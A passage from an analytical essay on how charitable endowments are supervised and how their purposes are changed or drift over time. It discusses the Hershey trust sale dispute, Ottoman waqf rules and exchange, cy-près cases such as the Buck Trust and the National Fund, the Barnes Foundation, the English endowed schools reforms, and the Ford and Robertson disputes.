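
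The trustees received two bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion. By then the chairman of the trustees had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On 17 September, after ten hours of discussion, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject both bids. The shares fell the next day from $73.81 to $65.

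Klick and Sitkoff used these price movements to estimate what the sale would have been worth. They worked out how Hershey's shares had moved with the stock market over a hundred trading days, predicted how the shares would have moved on 25 July without the news, and treated the rest of the change, 25.5%, as the effect of the planned sale. They made the same calculation for 600 other days to test whether the jump could be chance, and it was far outside the usual range. Some competitors' shares also rose on 25 July, perhaps for an unrelated reason, but allowing for this only reduced the effect to 22.6%.

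They concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of the shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the school's trust. Both figures are too high because the 25.5% rise was applied to the company's value after the rise, $10.7 billion. The company was worth about $8.5 billion before the news, so the gain was about $2.2 billion and the trust's share about $700 million, or 12% of its assets. The Capital Research Center mistakenly gives the whole $2.7 billion as the school's loss.

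Not all of the shareholders' loss was a loss to society. If a buyer had raised profits by closing a factory, part of the gain would have come at the workers' expense. A buyer might also have paid too much because its managers wanted a bigger company. Klick and Sitkoff reply that this makes no difference to the trust, which could have sold to such a buyer and spent the money on its purpose. They are right about the trust, but a high offer may reflect the buyer's plans for the company rather than the trustees' failures. This weakens Klick and Sitkoff's claim that trustees with 77% of the votes must have supervised the company badly.

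The case against Fisher is stronger than the case against the trustees. His legal duty was to protect a charity for poor children, but he used it to protect jobs in the state where he was seeking votes. His television advertisements claimed he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. If so, the trust's $700 million loss comes to more than $110,000 a job, and the children's fund got no financial benefit in return. Apart from Fisher, only the trustees spoke for the children in court, and he was suing them.

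Fisher can be defended in part. A court could lift an injunction later but could not easily undo a sale, and Hershey had cared about the town as well as the school. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which takes the side of donors, accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted for or against the sale, but condemns how Fisher and the courts handled the case. It notes that Hershey had considered selling the company more than once.

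In 2016 Hershey rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez, almost twice Wrigley's earlier offer, so keeping the shares had not been a disaster. But it could still have been an imprudent gamble, because the trustees' duty was to the children, who would have suffered if it had failed.

Fisher lost the election, but his position prevailed in Pennsylvania. Ten trustees stepped down after the affair, and four new ones, all from the centre of the state, joined the board. A law passed that November requires charitable trustees to consider how their investment decisions affect the community. If the attorney general objects to the sale of a controlling stake like the one in Hershey, the trustees must prove that the sale is necessary. Even so, in 2007 the company announced plant closures, layoffs and a new factory in Mexico.

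The dispute over the shares drew attention away from the larger question of why so much money served so few children. By 2005 the trust had $8.8 billion, but the school began that year with no more pupils than in 1963. The $8.8 billion came to more than $5 million for each of the 1,700 places the school had a few years later. The judge had given the trust's wealth as a reason to block the sale, since its income already covered the school's costs. Neither he nor Fisher had asked in the case why the school had so few pupils for its wealth.

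### Who supervises the supervisor

The voters supervised Fisher, and most of them had no connection with the school. A judge or a regulator needs supervising for the same reasons as a manager, and so does whoever supervises them.

Adding layers of supervision helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a faithful supervisor catches half of all wrongdoing, but that 40% of supervisors are lazy or corrupt and catch none. A single supervisor then has a 30% chance of catching a given theft. A second supervisor, placed over the first and no better than him, corrects 30% of the cases in which the first fails to do his job. This reduces those failures from 40% to 28% of cases and raises the chance of catching the theft to 36%. A third layer raises it to about 37%, and further layers can never raise it above 37.5%. In this invented example, it would be better to find a single supervisor who is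 more honest or more capable.

Publicity has been one partial answer, and it relies on people outside the chain. Robert Whiston's pamphlet on cathedrals and the "Broken Trust" essay in Hawaii both reached readers who owed the managers nothing, and Fisman and Hubbard note that the press often exposes a scandal before an attorney general acts. Publicity works best when the facts are simple and shocking, such as a trustee's million-dollar salary. At Hershey it made things worse for the trust, because the risk that the town might lose its factory made a better story than the trust's undiversified portfolio.

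Registers make supervision more reliable. Brougham's commissioners had to travel the country to learn which charities existed, whereas anyone can now look up an English charity's trustees and accounts. Ottoman courts also kept registers of deeds, without which a judge could not have known what a founder had ordered. But a register contains only what managers report, and it helps supervision only if someone reads it.

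A founder can also give a rival institution a reason to watch for neglect. The London merchant John Kendrick, who died in 1624, left money to the town of Reading to provide work for its poor. If the town neglected his instructions for a year, the property was to go to Christ's Hospital, a school in London. The school eventually claimed the property, and in 1849 the courts upheld the clause. Unlike a bishop or an attorney general, Christ's Hospital stood to gain directly from discovering neglect.

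The weakness is that the rival wants the money more than it wants the poor of Reading to have work. It may ignore a small failure in the hope of a larger one, or go to court over a trivial breach. Hurrem Sultan's kitchen in Jerusalem had a similar problem. The supervisor in Istanbul was to receive any surplus, so he had a reason to stop the manager from stealing but also to want fewer people fed.

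Appeals can correct a biased or careless supervisor. Ottoman subjects could bypass a local judge and petition the sultan's council, if they could bear the cost, and since 2008 English charities have been able to challenge the Charity Commission before a tribunal. But appeal judges often defer to the first decision. When the Hershey trustees appealed, the court asked only whether there were any reasonable grounds for the injunction, and upheld it by four votes to one.

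An appeal also needs somebody with legal standing to bring it. Once the trustees had voted against selling, nobody with standing wanted to argue that a sale would be better for the children.

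## Fixed instructions that go out of date, and the legal ways to change them

A supervisor judges a manager by how well they follow the founder's instructions. This works while the instructions still make sense, but a manager can follow an outdated deed exactly and still waste the income every year. Someone then has to decide whether to change the deed, and could abuse that power.

### Mission and management

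Under static perpetuity, the founder of a waqf fixed both the service it provided and the way later managers had to run it.

Kuran illustrates a frozen mission with a caravanserai, an inn for merchants and their animals. Two centuries after the founder's death, trade moves to another route and the inn stands idle. Unless the founder gave permission, the manager cannot spend the income on a port, or even on an inn along the new road. Jurists disagreed about temporary missions, such as helping the victims of one flood, but founders still created them. Once those victims had recovered, the manager could help the victims of the next flood but could not build a dam, because preventing floods was a new purpose.

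A waqf's management rules could also be restrictive. If the founder wrote that a farm was to grow cabbages, the manager could not turn it into an apple orchard, but could if she wrote only that the farm should earn an income. If she forgot to provide for repairs, the manager could not cut wages for a year to mend the roof. Small waqfs that each supplied water to a few streets could not pool their money to build a better system unless their founders had allowed it.

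Founders could loosen these rules in advance. IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf*, an extract from a history by Cizakca, lists the powers that founders commonly reserved for themselves. They could raise or cut a beneficiary's share, admit or exclude people, put some payments ahead of others, change the terms or the purpose, and sell or exchange the property. Normally a founder could change the shares only once, unless he had reserved the right for life. The standard Ottoman deed also listed changes that the manager could make, but usually only one set. If he made them in the tenth year, his successors could make none. Kuran (2013), in *Political Legacies of the Waqf*, concludes that every waqf that obeyed classical law would eventually become impossible to change. He adds that the manager had no duty to be efficient. A school's manager had to hire the teachers the founder had prescribed,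 even if the pupils did not learn to read.

The soup kitchen in Jerusalem is a real example, unlike the invented inn and cabbage farm. Hurrem's officials enlarged the staff while she was alive. In 1789 some employees asked for a money changer because the kitchen was handling more and more money, but the manager refused, since Hurrem had not provided for the post. The loss was small, and the rule may also have given him a respectable excuse to save a salary.

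### Why founders chose rigidity

If a founder allows managers to replace a useless inn, a dishonest manager can use that power to sell a good one to his cousin. Iskender Pasha, who governed Egypt from 1556 to 1559, endowed a religious complex and directed that after his death two-thirds of any surplus should go to the foundation and one-third to his heirs. The terms later changed to give the heirs two-thirds. This was legal, since founders could reserve the power to amend a deed, but it halved the foundation's share.

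How much freedom a founder should give managers depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose managers with wide discretion keep the endowment's work up to date but take 30% of the income for themselves, so the endowment always does 70% of the good it could. Managers under rigid rules take nothing, but their instructions lose a fixed percentage of their usefulness each year.

| Usefulness lost each year | Rigid endowment falls below 70% after | Its average usefulness if a court updates the rules every 25 years |
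|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 179 years | 98% |
| 1% | 36 years | 89% |
| 2% | 18 years | 79% |
| 5% | 7 years | 58% |

If the economy changes by 0.2% a year, a founder could reasonably choose rigid rules and not worry about the next century and a half. Kuran thinks the founders of early waqfs lived in an economy that changed about this slowly. At 5% a year, rigid rules do more harm than a greedy manager within a decade. At rates in between, occasional updating by an honest outsider works better than either, as long as it costs little. At 2%, its advantage is nine percentage points, which a long lawsuit or a large bribe could cancel out.

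The numbers are invented, and real change is less steady, since an inn can lose all its guests when a road closes. The share that managers take also depends on supervision. A founder can safely grant more discretion where supervision is good, so the case for rigid instructions is strongest where nobody supervises the managers.

Simon Guggenheim, an American mining magnate and former senator, gave his trustees discretion when he set up a foundation in memory of his son. Brody quotes his 1925 letter to them, in which he set out his wishes but said that nobody could foresee the future. If the trustees ever thought it wisest to disregard his wishes, he wrote, they would conform best to them by using their own judgement. This protects the foundation against changes that nobody could predict, but it also prevents critics who believe the trustees have gone wrong from using the founder's words against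 them.

### Were waqfs rigid in practice?

Many historians think that waqfs were less fixed in practice than in the law books. Moumtaz (2021), in *Calling All Waqf Haters*, treats the idea that waqfs were unchanging and obstructed the market as a popular belief that scholars have already debunked. She cites the historian Randi Deguilhem, who wrote that waqf properties often changed hands.

Kuran himself gives many examples of flexibility. Some founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, told their managers to use their own judgement in business. The courts there let waqfs adjust payments to market conditions and offer long, cheap leases to tenants who would improve run-down property. Deeds sometimes disappeared or became unreadable, which left judges to decide how the waqf should work. In the seventeenth century, a Palestinian jurist ruled on a rich mosque whose congregation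 had moved away. He allowed its endowment to go to another mosque if the transfer seemed reasonable, without asking what the founder would have wanted.

Hoexter argues in *The Idea of Charity* that the law kept endowments perpetual in principle while long leases and exchanges let practice adapt, although she concedes that some would call the remaining permanence a fiction. She also describes how governments controlled the largest endowments by appointing their managers. The rulers of Algiers decided how much of the income meant for the poor of Mecca and Medina to send there, and spent some of the rest on other public needs. This arrangement was flexible, but the poor of the two cities had no say in it.

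Kuran accepts that waqfs changed but argues that change was expensive. If the founder had not explicitly allowed a sale, he was presumed to have forbidden it, and any change could bring a lawsuit. Some judges read a deed literally and others by its spirit, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on a conjunction. *Waqf Corruption and Its Degradation of Civic Life* (2023), a later chapter by Kuran, adds that judges commonly withheld permission for changes until someone bribed them.

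Classical law limited waqf leases to one year, or three for land, so that no manager could give property away for a generation. But a tenant who might have to leave next year had little reason to mend the roof. Managers therefore evaded the limit by signing long contracts that lapsed for a few days at intervals and then resumed. Tenants invested more and kept the buildings in better repair, but in time their children inherited the leases, some families claimed to own the property outright, and the waqf lost control over its rent.

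Kuran also argues that historians see only the changes that people attempted. A manager who expected to face a lawsuit or pay a large bribe might never apply to the court, and nobody would have recorded his decision. A collection of successful applications is therefore not good evidence of flexibility. But managers who quietly broke the rules also had reason to leave no record, so the archives may instead understate flexibility. Lawsuits are little help in deciding between these possibilities. About 17% of the 9,074 commercial cases in Kuran's database from seventeenth-century Istanbul concerned a waqf, but waqfs may have held a larger share of the city's property.

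Better evidence for Kuran's argument comes from the nineteenth century, when waqfs had to cope with much faster change. Water conduits had led to public fountains, but residents now wanted water in their houses. Cities also needed sewers and traffic control. Istanbul opened a modern municipality on a European model in 1856, Tunis did the same in 1858, and both took over some of the work of waqfs. Western governments encouraged this partly to gain influence over the cities, so the change doesn't show only that municipalities were more efficient. Still, if waqfs had adapted easily, residents would have had less reason to demand an alternative.

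Kuran's boldest claim is that rigid rules damaged respect for the law, because rule-breaking becomes normal when managers have to break rules to repair a building. He links this to modern corruption, noting that in a 2000 survey of business opinion, Western European countries averaged 7.7 out of 10 for honesty, compared with 4.3 for five countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The scores don't establish that waqfs were responsible, since the regions also differ in wealth, colonial history and much else. It is easier to believe that rule-breaking became normal around the waqfs themselves. This reduced public support for the waqf system, which later made it easier for governments to seize waqf property.

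Rigid endowments also existed outside Islam. Hoexter cites Gabriel Baer's comparison of endowments in many civilisations, which found that most were meant to be permanent and inalienable. Buddhist endowments were the exception, since Buddhists do not believe in permanence. But Baer also found that endowments elsewhere were in many ways more flexible than the waqf. Kuran similarly describes the difference between Europe and the Middle East as one of degree.

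### Poor relief as the last resort

Because the poor were the final beneficiaries of every waqf, the income of a waqf supporting an abandoned caravanserai would eventually go to a soup kitchen or a shelter. A judge only had to accept that the original purpose had failed, without working out what the founder would have wanted next.

This is simpler than the common-law approach, which requires a court to look for the founder's intentions. But a judge might take years to declare an inn useless, and the money would then go to feeding people even if the town badly needed a bridge. Kuran suggests that Islamic cities may therefore have ended up with too much poor relief. Soup kitchens in Istanbul fed 30,000 people a day, and some Turkish historians have blamed them for creating an idle class. The number of people fed does not show that anyone stopped working to get the meals, and Kuran leaves the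 question open.

Some jurists made failure less of a problem by not requiring waqfs to be perpetual. *Waqf, Its Substitution (Istibdāl), and Selected Resolutions of Islāmic Fiqh Academy India* (al-Fijawi, Aung and Gamon) reports that the Maliki school, one of the four schools of Sunni law, let a founder set a time limit after which he could take the property back. The Hanafi school, which the Ottomans followed, did not allow this.

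### Exchanging the property

Istibdal replaces the property that funds a waqf with another property or with cash, while keeping the waqf's purpose the same. For example, if a town grows until it surrounds a waqf's field, the manager can exchange the field for a much larger one outside the new limits. A cash waqf may need to make a similar exchange when the government changes the currency.

Most jurists objected to ordinary sales because they held that endowed property belonged to God. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, thought the founder normally remained the owner, but his two leading students took the majority view. The schools differed on how serious a property's problems had to be before an exchange was acceptable.

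The Shafi'i school was the strictest and forbade people to sell even a completely ruined mosque, because somebody might restore it one day. The Malikis almost never allowed the exchange of land and buildings, but they allowed it for movable property that no longer earned enough to serve its purpose. The Hanbali school allowed the exchange of any property, movable or not, that people could no longer use. *Istibdal Harta Wakaf Dari Perspektif Mazhab Syafi'e*, a Malaysian study, notes that exchange is now a popular way to develop waqf land, but that Shafi'i rules often do not allow it.

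The Hanafis were the most liberal, but they disagreed among themselves. The main opinions came from Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, both students of Abu Hanifa, and from a later jurist, Hilal.

| Situation | In favour of exchange | Against exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The founder reserved the power to exchange | Abu Yusuf and most Hanafis | Al-Shaybani, who ignored the reservation but upheld the waqf; others rejected both |
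| The property no longer covers its costs | The great majority, if a judge agrees that the waqf will benefit | Very few |
| The property still works, but another would earn more | Abu Yusuf, with a judge's permission | Hilal, who feared corruption |
| The founder forbade any exchange | Abu Yusuf, if a judge finds that the waqf will benefit | Others, who held that nobody could override the founder |

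Hilal and Abu Yusuf were arguing about the same trade-off as the founders. A judge cannot easily misrepresent whether a building is ruined. But to decide whether another property would earn more, he has to compare two valuations, and a friend of the manager may have supplied both. In the 1540s Ebussuud, the chief jurist of the Ottoman empire, began requiring the sultan's approval as well as a judge's for any exchange the founder had not authorised. This made it harder for a local judge to sell a waqf's property for a bribe, but it also involved the sultan's government in every honest exchange of this kind.

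Founders had reason to worry. Shortly before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, a judge there ruled that somebody could buy the land under al-Azhar, the mosque and college in Cairo, to build a mansion. He should have refused under the Shafi'i law that then prevailed in Egypt. One historian has argued that this scandal prompted the conquest, though that probably overstates its importance. By contrast, the managers in Algiers whom Hoexter studied made fair and profitable exchanges.

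### Cy-près and the purpose of a gift

English law uses a doctrine called cy-près to change a charitable trust's purpose. The name comes from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Church courts in England developed the doctrine, and the Court of Chancery and American courts later adopted it. Traditionally, a judge had to find that the founder's purpose had become impossible or impracticable, and that the founder had a general charitable intention, meaning he would have preferred the money to go to a similar charity rather than to his heirs. The judge then chose a new purpose close to the old one.

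Francis Jackson of Boston left $10,000 in his will to turn public opinion against slavery. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court let the money be used to educate freed slaves. Few people would object, and Jackson would probably have been pleased.

American courts tend to assume that a founder had a general charitable intention even where this is improbable, according to the legal historian Lawrence Friedman. Adam Hirsch agrees in a 2025 review of an essay by Friedman for the website Jotwell. Courts have removed racial restrictions from trusts whose founders were convinced segregationists. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, courts now presume the intention for the first 21 years unless somebody proves otherwise, and treat it as certain after that. Hirsch concludes that in the long run a charitable trust preserves the founder's name but not his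 vision.

Brody thought in 1997 that courts changed purposes too little. She and Hirsch can both be right, because a judge may readily conclude that a founder would have accepted some change but still refuse to accept that the original purpose has failed. The dispute over the Buck Trust in California was about such a refusal.

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her fortune to the San Francisco Foundation to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Most of it was oil shares worth roughly $10 million. Shell bought the oil company in 1979, and by the mid-1980s the trust had nearly $400 million, or about $1,800 for every resident of one of the richest counties in the country. In 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in poorer counties around San Francisco Bay. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the increase,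 and that spending so much in Marin was a poor use of charity.

The county and the attorney general opposed the request, and after a trial of about six months in 1986, Judge Homer Thompson rejected it. He held that cy-près could not be applied just because the money would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation gave up the trust, and a new Marin foundation took over. Part of the income went to a few large projects that had to be based in Marin but could benefit people everywhere, among them an institute for research on ageing.

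Thompson had a strong reason for this rule. There is almost always a better use for money somewhere, so if greater need were enough to change a gift's purpose, no purpose would be safe for more than a few years. Donors would learn this and might give less. But his test did not account for the size of the change. Buck's gift had grown forty-fold and was no longer the gift she had made. A court could have protected the amount she expected to give to Marin, adjusted for inflation, and released the rest. The poor of Oakland, across the bay, depended on the foundation to make this argument for them.

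English law now uses a broader test. Since 1960 a court, or usually the Charity Commission, has been able to change a charitable gift's purpose when, considering the spirit of the gift, the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money. It must weigh how close the new purpose is to the old one against how useful it would be today.

A British court applied these rules to the National Fund, which a banker, Gaspard Farrer, set up anonymously in 1928 with about £500,000. The money was to grow until it could pay off the whole national debt, and nobody benefited from it in the meantime. By 2022 the fund had about £600 million, but the debt had grown from roughly £7.5 billion to over £2 trillion. The fund had gone from one part in 15,000 of the debt to about one in 3,700, and at that pace it would have needed another five and a half centuries to cover the whole debt.

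The attorney general asked the High Court to end the wait. The trustee wanted to turn the fund into a grant-making charity, but in 2022 the judge sent the money to the government to reduce the debt. This was almost what Farrer wanted, but £600 million was about two days of government borrowing. The trustee could have kept the capital and given charities £24 million a year by paying out 4%. The attorney general, who proposed the plan the judge chose, belonged to the government that received the money, and nobody in court had the job of representing people who might have received the grants. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because Farrer had made his purpose unusually clear.

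### Changing the administrative terms

Cy-près is slow because a court has to find that the purpose has failed. If an instruction concerns only how trustees carry out the purpose, they can ask the court to change it under a different rule, called deviation. The court asks whether, because of circumstances the founder did not anticipate, obeying the instruction would defeat or substantially impair the purpose.

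Deviation can even let a charity spend capital that the founder told it to keep. Brody cites a Mississippi case from 1948 in which a woman had endowed a home for old people and the income was no longer enough. The court reasoned that she would have wanted the trustees to spend the capital rather than evict the residents while the fund grew. In a New York case from 1939, by contrast, the court refused to let a hospital pay its mortgage from an endowment meant for ordinary running costs. Franklin's trustees in Boston and Philadelphia also went to court repeatedly to loosen restrictions that kept their money idle.

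The best-known American example is the Barnes Foundation. Albert Barnes, who made his fortune from an antiseptic, collected paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others, and in 1922 founded a school of art appreciation around them in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. He ordered the trustees to keep the pictures exactly where they hung after his death, and not to lend or sell them. He also limited public visits and restricted how the trustees could invest the endowment. Barnes died in 1951, and over the following decades inflation, cautious investments and expensive lawsuits used up most of the endowment's value, while the paintings came to be worth billions of dollars.

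In 2002 the trustees of the Barnes Foundation asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to move its art collection from Merion to central Philadelphia and enlarge their board from five members to fifteen. Three large foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if the court agreed. The foundation's purpose had not failed, since students were still studying the pictures. But in 2004 Judge Stanley Ott treated the location as an administrative detail and concluded that the foundation could not survive in Merion. The new museum opened in 2012, with rooms that copy the originals and the pictures hung in the same places.

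The result depended on how Judge Ott classified Barnes's instructions. If the suburban house was only a means of teaching people to look at pictures, moving the collection made sense when the money ran out. If Barnes had meant the house, the garden and the small classes to be part of the gift, the trustees were changing the purpose and should have had to pass the stricter test. Opponents also thought the foundation could have sold a few lesser works not on display. Ott considered such alternatives and found them insufficient, but he complained that the attorney general's office had supported the foundation instead of testing its case. Supervision had failed again, and Ott heard a one-sided argument about whether a less drastic remedy existed.

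A trial like this is too expensive for a small fund, such as $20,000 that a donor left decades ago for a shorthand prize. At a 4% payout the fund produces $800 a year, and the legal fees for a single application could use up several years' income. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law that every American state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form, covers funds that charities hold themselves. It lets a charity change a restriction without going to court if the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old, and the restriction has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The charity must notify the attorney general, wait 60 days and use the money consistently with the purposes the donor stated. Some states have raised the $25,000 limit.

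The charity therefore decides for itself unless an official objects, and state regulators have very few staff to read the notices. This is sensible for small sums, because a charity could abuse the rule by declaring every inconvenient restriction wasteful but would gain only a few hundred dollars a year each time. For larger funds, UPMIFA leaves the decision to courts, which can apply versions of both deviation and cy-près. It also lets a living donor agree to release a restriction.

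### When Parliament rewrites the instructions

Judges change endowments one at a time, and sometimes so cautiously that legislators step in, as happened with England's grammar schools. Many sixteenth-century founders had left land to fund free Latin and Greek lessons for boys, but by 1800 merchants in growing industrial towns wanted their sons to learn modern languages and mathematics.

In Leeds, the trustees of the grammar school's property wanted to spend some of its growing income on teachers of French, German and mathematics. The headmaster objected, and in 1805 the case came before Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor. Eldon relied on Samuel Johnson's dictionary, which defined a grammar school as one that taught the learned languages grammatically. He said he had to decide what the founder had intended the school to teach, even if something else might suit the young people of Leeds better.

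Eldon also had the beneficiaries in mind, although reformers treated his judgment as the worst kind of obedience to the dead. He observed that the new subjects would mostly help merchants whose clerks needed French and German for trade, and he feared that those subjects would drive out the poor boys who came for Latin. In his view, the trustees were about to hand a charity for the poor to their own social class. But few poor families may have wanted what he was protecting. The historian Richard Tompson has shown that many grammar schools taught practical subjects anyway, so the judgment probably affected the law more than it affected classrooms.

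Parliament responded with the *Grammar Schools Act 1840*, which let judges widen what a school taught and whom it admitted when a dispute reached them, as long as they considered the founder's intentions. They generally could not drop Latin and Greek unless the school was too poor to teach them. A school still had to go to court, so change came slowly, and in the 1860s a royal commission found many endowed schools that taught little and had few pupils.

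The Endowed Schools Act of 1869 gave three commissioners, instead of the courts, the power to write new rules for almost any endowed school. The commissioners had to make the endowment as useful as possible for educating boys and girls, and to extend its benefits to girls as far as they could. They did not have to show that the old purpose had failed. If an endowment was less than fifty years old, its governors had to consent. Charities for outdated purposes, such as dowries for poor girls or ransoms for captives, could also become educational endowments if their trustees agreed. The government's education committee had to approve each new set of rules, and either house of Parliament could reject it.

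This was the most effective of the tools, and within a few years the commissioners had reorganised hundreds of schools or drawn up plans to do so. Girls gained schools that no judge would have interpreted a founder's will as providing. But the commissioners disliked free education, which they thought encouraged bad teaching and attracted families who could afford to pay. They often replaced free places for local children with fees and scholarships awarded by examination. A clever poor child might win a scholarship, but middle-class children had usually been better taught, so some of the income that founders had left to the poor now helped richer families.

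Local people protested, and they had more influence than the almsmen and schoolboys of earlier disputes because some of them could vote. In 1871 the House of Lords rejected the commissioners' plan for Emanuel Hospital, a charity school in Westminster that the City of London governed. Three years later a new Conservative government abolished the commissioners' posts and gave their powers to the Charity Commission.

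## How purposes drift without any rule being broken

When the endowed schools commissioners rewrote a school's rules, everyone could see what had changed, and the people who lost by it could object. An endowment's purpose can also change without anyone rewriting its rules. Suppose a founder leaves land to relieve the poor of a parish. The trustees begin by handing out bread, later decide that it is better to teach trades, and finally pay for research into unemployment. Each step is a fair reading of "relieve the poor", yet after sixty years the poor of the parish receive nothing. This differs both from theft, where a manager pockets the rent, and from lawful amendment, where the parish runs out of poor people and a court sends the money to the next parish under cy-près.

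Trustees sometimes break rules as a purpose gradually drifts, but drift is hardest to stop when they break none, because a supervisor has no breach to punish and no single decision to reverse.

### Where the movement comes from

Founders often choose vague wording because precise wording goes out of date. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, a pair of opposing essays from the 1990s by Heather Higgins and Michael Joyce, describes a trust set up in 1849 to help travellers passing through St Louis on their way to settle the West. By 1900 there were hardly any such travellers, and it took seven court cases over more than thirty years to change the trust's purpose. John D. Rockefeller's lawyer wanted to spare the Rockefeller Foundation this trouble, so he argued that living trustees should decide what the money was for. Congress refused to charter the foundation,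 but New York State chartered it in 1913, and many later founders copied the foundation's broad terms.

Broad terms let trustees pursue the same aim in opposite ways. In Higgins's example, a donor who wants to help inner-city schoolchildren favours handing out condoms. His successors think this does harm and pay for abstinence lessons instead, which also fits the aim of helping inner-city schoolchildren.

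Purposes also drift when trustees choose their own successors. A new trustee usually learns the purpose from colleagues, so she compares a proposal with what the board did last year and seldom with what the founder wrote. Keeping the founder's family on the board does not reliably prevent this. Higgins notes that Rockefeller's son, who ran the foundation, had different views from his father, and Joyce thinks that relatives are as likely as employees to lead a foundation away from its founder's purpose.

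Professional staff bring the norms of their profession with them. Higgins points out that a grant officer will probably change jobs, so she needs the respect of people at other foundations, and the easiest way to earn it is to support what they support. Grant recipients are well placed to notice a change but reluctant to annoy a funder.

New funders can also pull an endowment away from its purpose. Suppose an endowment once paid all of a school's costs, but those costs rise with the economy and the endowment grows more slowly. Other people then pay the rest, and they may want a different kind of school. The Barnes Foundation's trustees faced this when three larger foundations offered to help raise money if the paintings could move to Philadelphia.

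Deeds can also be lost or replaced. When nobody can read the founder's instructions, a judge has to rely mostly on what earlier managers did, so their departures from those instructions become the new standard. At the Hospital of St Cross, the 1696 statement of customs served as the rule for a century and a half.

### How small changes add up

If each generation of trustees serves for ten years and keeps 95% of the purpose it inherits, about 60% of the original purpose is left after one century and about 21% after three. Each generation could still truthfully report that it had kept nearly everything it was given.

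The result depends heavily on the rate of loss and on whether anyone goes back to the deed. In the last row of this table, each generation loses 5% of what it inherits, then recovers a tenth of everything that is missing.

| What each generation does | Purpose left after 10 generations | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 99% | 90% | 74% |
| Keeps 95% | 60% | 21% |
| Keeps 90% | 35% | 4% |
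| Keeps 95%, then recovers a tenth of what is missing | 75% | 69% |

In the last case the purpose never falls below 69%, however long the endowment lasts. Modest, regular correction therefore preserves more of the purpose over three centuries than cutting the loss in each generation from 10% to 5%. This favors a clear deed that trustees reread often. Joyce recommends that donors leave a full explanation of their views, comparable to *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the American constitution.

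The model is simplified, since nobody can measure a purpose as a percentage and real changes come in jumps, as when a board appoints a new president. It also assumes that every change leads further from the founder's purpose, but some changes cancel out. If each generation took a step of the same size in one direction or the other at random, thirty steps would typically leave the endowment only five or six steps from where it began. The model also treats every departure as a loss, even the disappearance of an obsolete rule, such as one about ransoming captives from pirates.

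### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, chartered the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its purposes were scientific, educational and charitable, "all for the public welfare." After both men had died, the family's bequests made it the largest foundation in the world. Higgins writes that Henry Ford objected to the idea of foundations, but taxes left him no other way to plan his estate and keep control of his company.

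Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then became the foundation's leading trustee. He appointed a committee under a San Francisco lawyer, Rowan Gaither, to write a statement of the foundation's mission, and he helped recruit more trustees from outside the family. In 1973 he still thought the Gaither report was good, but he called himself stupid for giving up control. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he told an interviewer.

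Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. In a letter to his fellow trustees, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and said this would shock many professional staff in philanthropy. Conservatives took the letter as proof that a foundation will turn against its founder. The Capital Research Center writes that by 1977 the Ford Foundation had abandoned both Detroit and free enterprise.

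Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, calls this a myth, arguing that a foundation cannot depart from its donors' intent if they never expressed one. Henry Ford II himself had appointed the committee that wrote the mission, helped choose the foundation's senior officers and served on the board for decades. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* adds that his resignation letter contained several complaints, and that the press concentrated on the one about capitalism. Ford also continued to praise the foundation's achievements.

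Fleishman is right that no trustee broke a rule, since almost any good work serves the public welfare. But a purpose that broad makes betrayal impossible by definition, and so it protects nothing the donor cared about. Henry Ford II's regret is good evidence of how control passed from the family to a self-renewing board and its staff, whether or not the new board did better, but it is weaker evidence of betrayal. The fortune was mostly that of his grandfather, who had published antisemitic articles in his own newspaper, so few of the foundation's critics would want it to have followed all of his opinions.

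The quarrel between the Ford family and the Ford Foundation lasted about forty years. Ford and Walker's *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended…* describes how the family, the company and the foundation worked together when Detroit went bankrupt in 2013. The foundation has since invested nearly $380 million in and around the city, and in 2019 its board appointed Henry Ford III as a trustee. Ford, a member of the family, and Walker, the foundation's president, both had reason to present the reconciliation warmly. But their account shows that trustees can also drift back towards a founder's concerns, which the 95% model rules out.

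### Robertson v. Princeton

Charles and Marie Robertson had a more definite purpose. In 1961 they gave $35 million from Marie's inherited A&P grocery fortune to support Princeton University's Woodrow Wilson School. The money went into a separate foundation, which was to prepare graduate students for government service, especially federal work in international affairs. Princeton appointed four of the foundation's trustees and the family appointed three.

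In 2002 the Robertsons' son William and other relatives sued. They said that only a small minority of graduates had taken the kind of job Charles and Marie had in mind, and that the university had spent the foundation's money on things that had little to do with its purpose. Princeton's side replied that a school can train people for government but cannot make them work there, that many graduates had gone into other forms of public service, and that the couple had knowingly given the university a majority on the board.

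The two sides settled in December 2008, shortly before the trial was due to start, so no court decided whether Princeton had broken the terms of the gift. Princeton kept the endowment, which had grown to several hundred million dollars, and gained full control of it. In return it agreed to pay $40 million towards the family's legal costs and $50 million, plus interest, to a new foundation that would prepare students for government.

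The family's complaint about graduates is unusual because anyone with the school's records could check it by counting how many went to work for the State Department. But the count does not show who was responsible for the result. By the 1990s private employers paid far more than the government, so even a school faithful to its purpose might have seen its graduates go elsewhere. In that case the purpose drifted because students' choices changed, and the trustees' fault, if any, was not responding.

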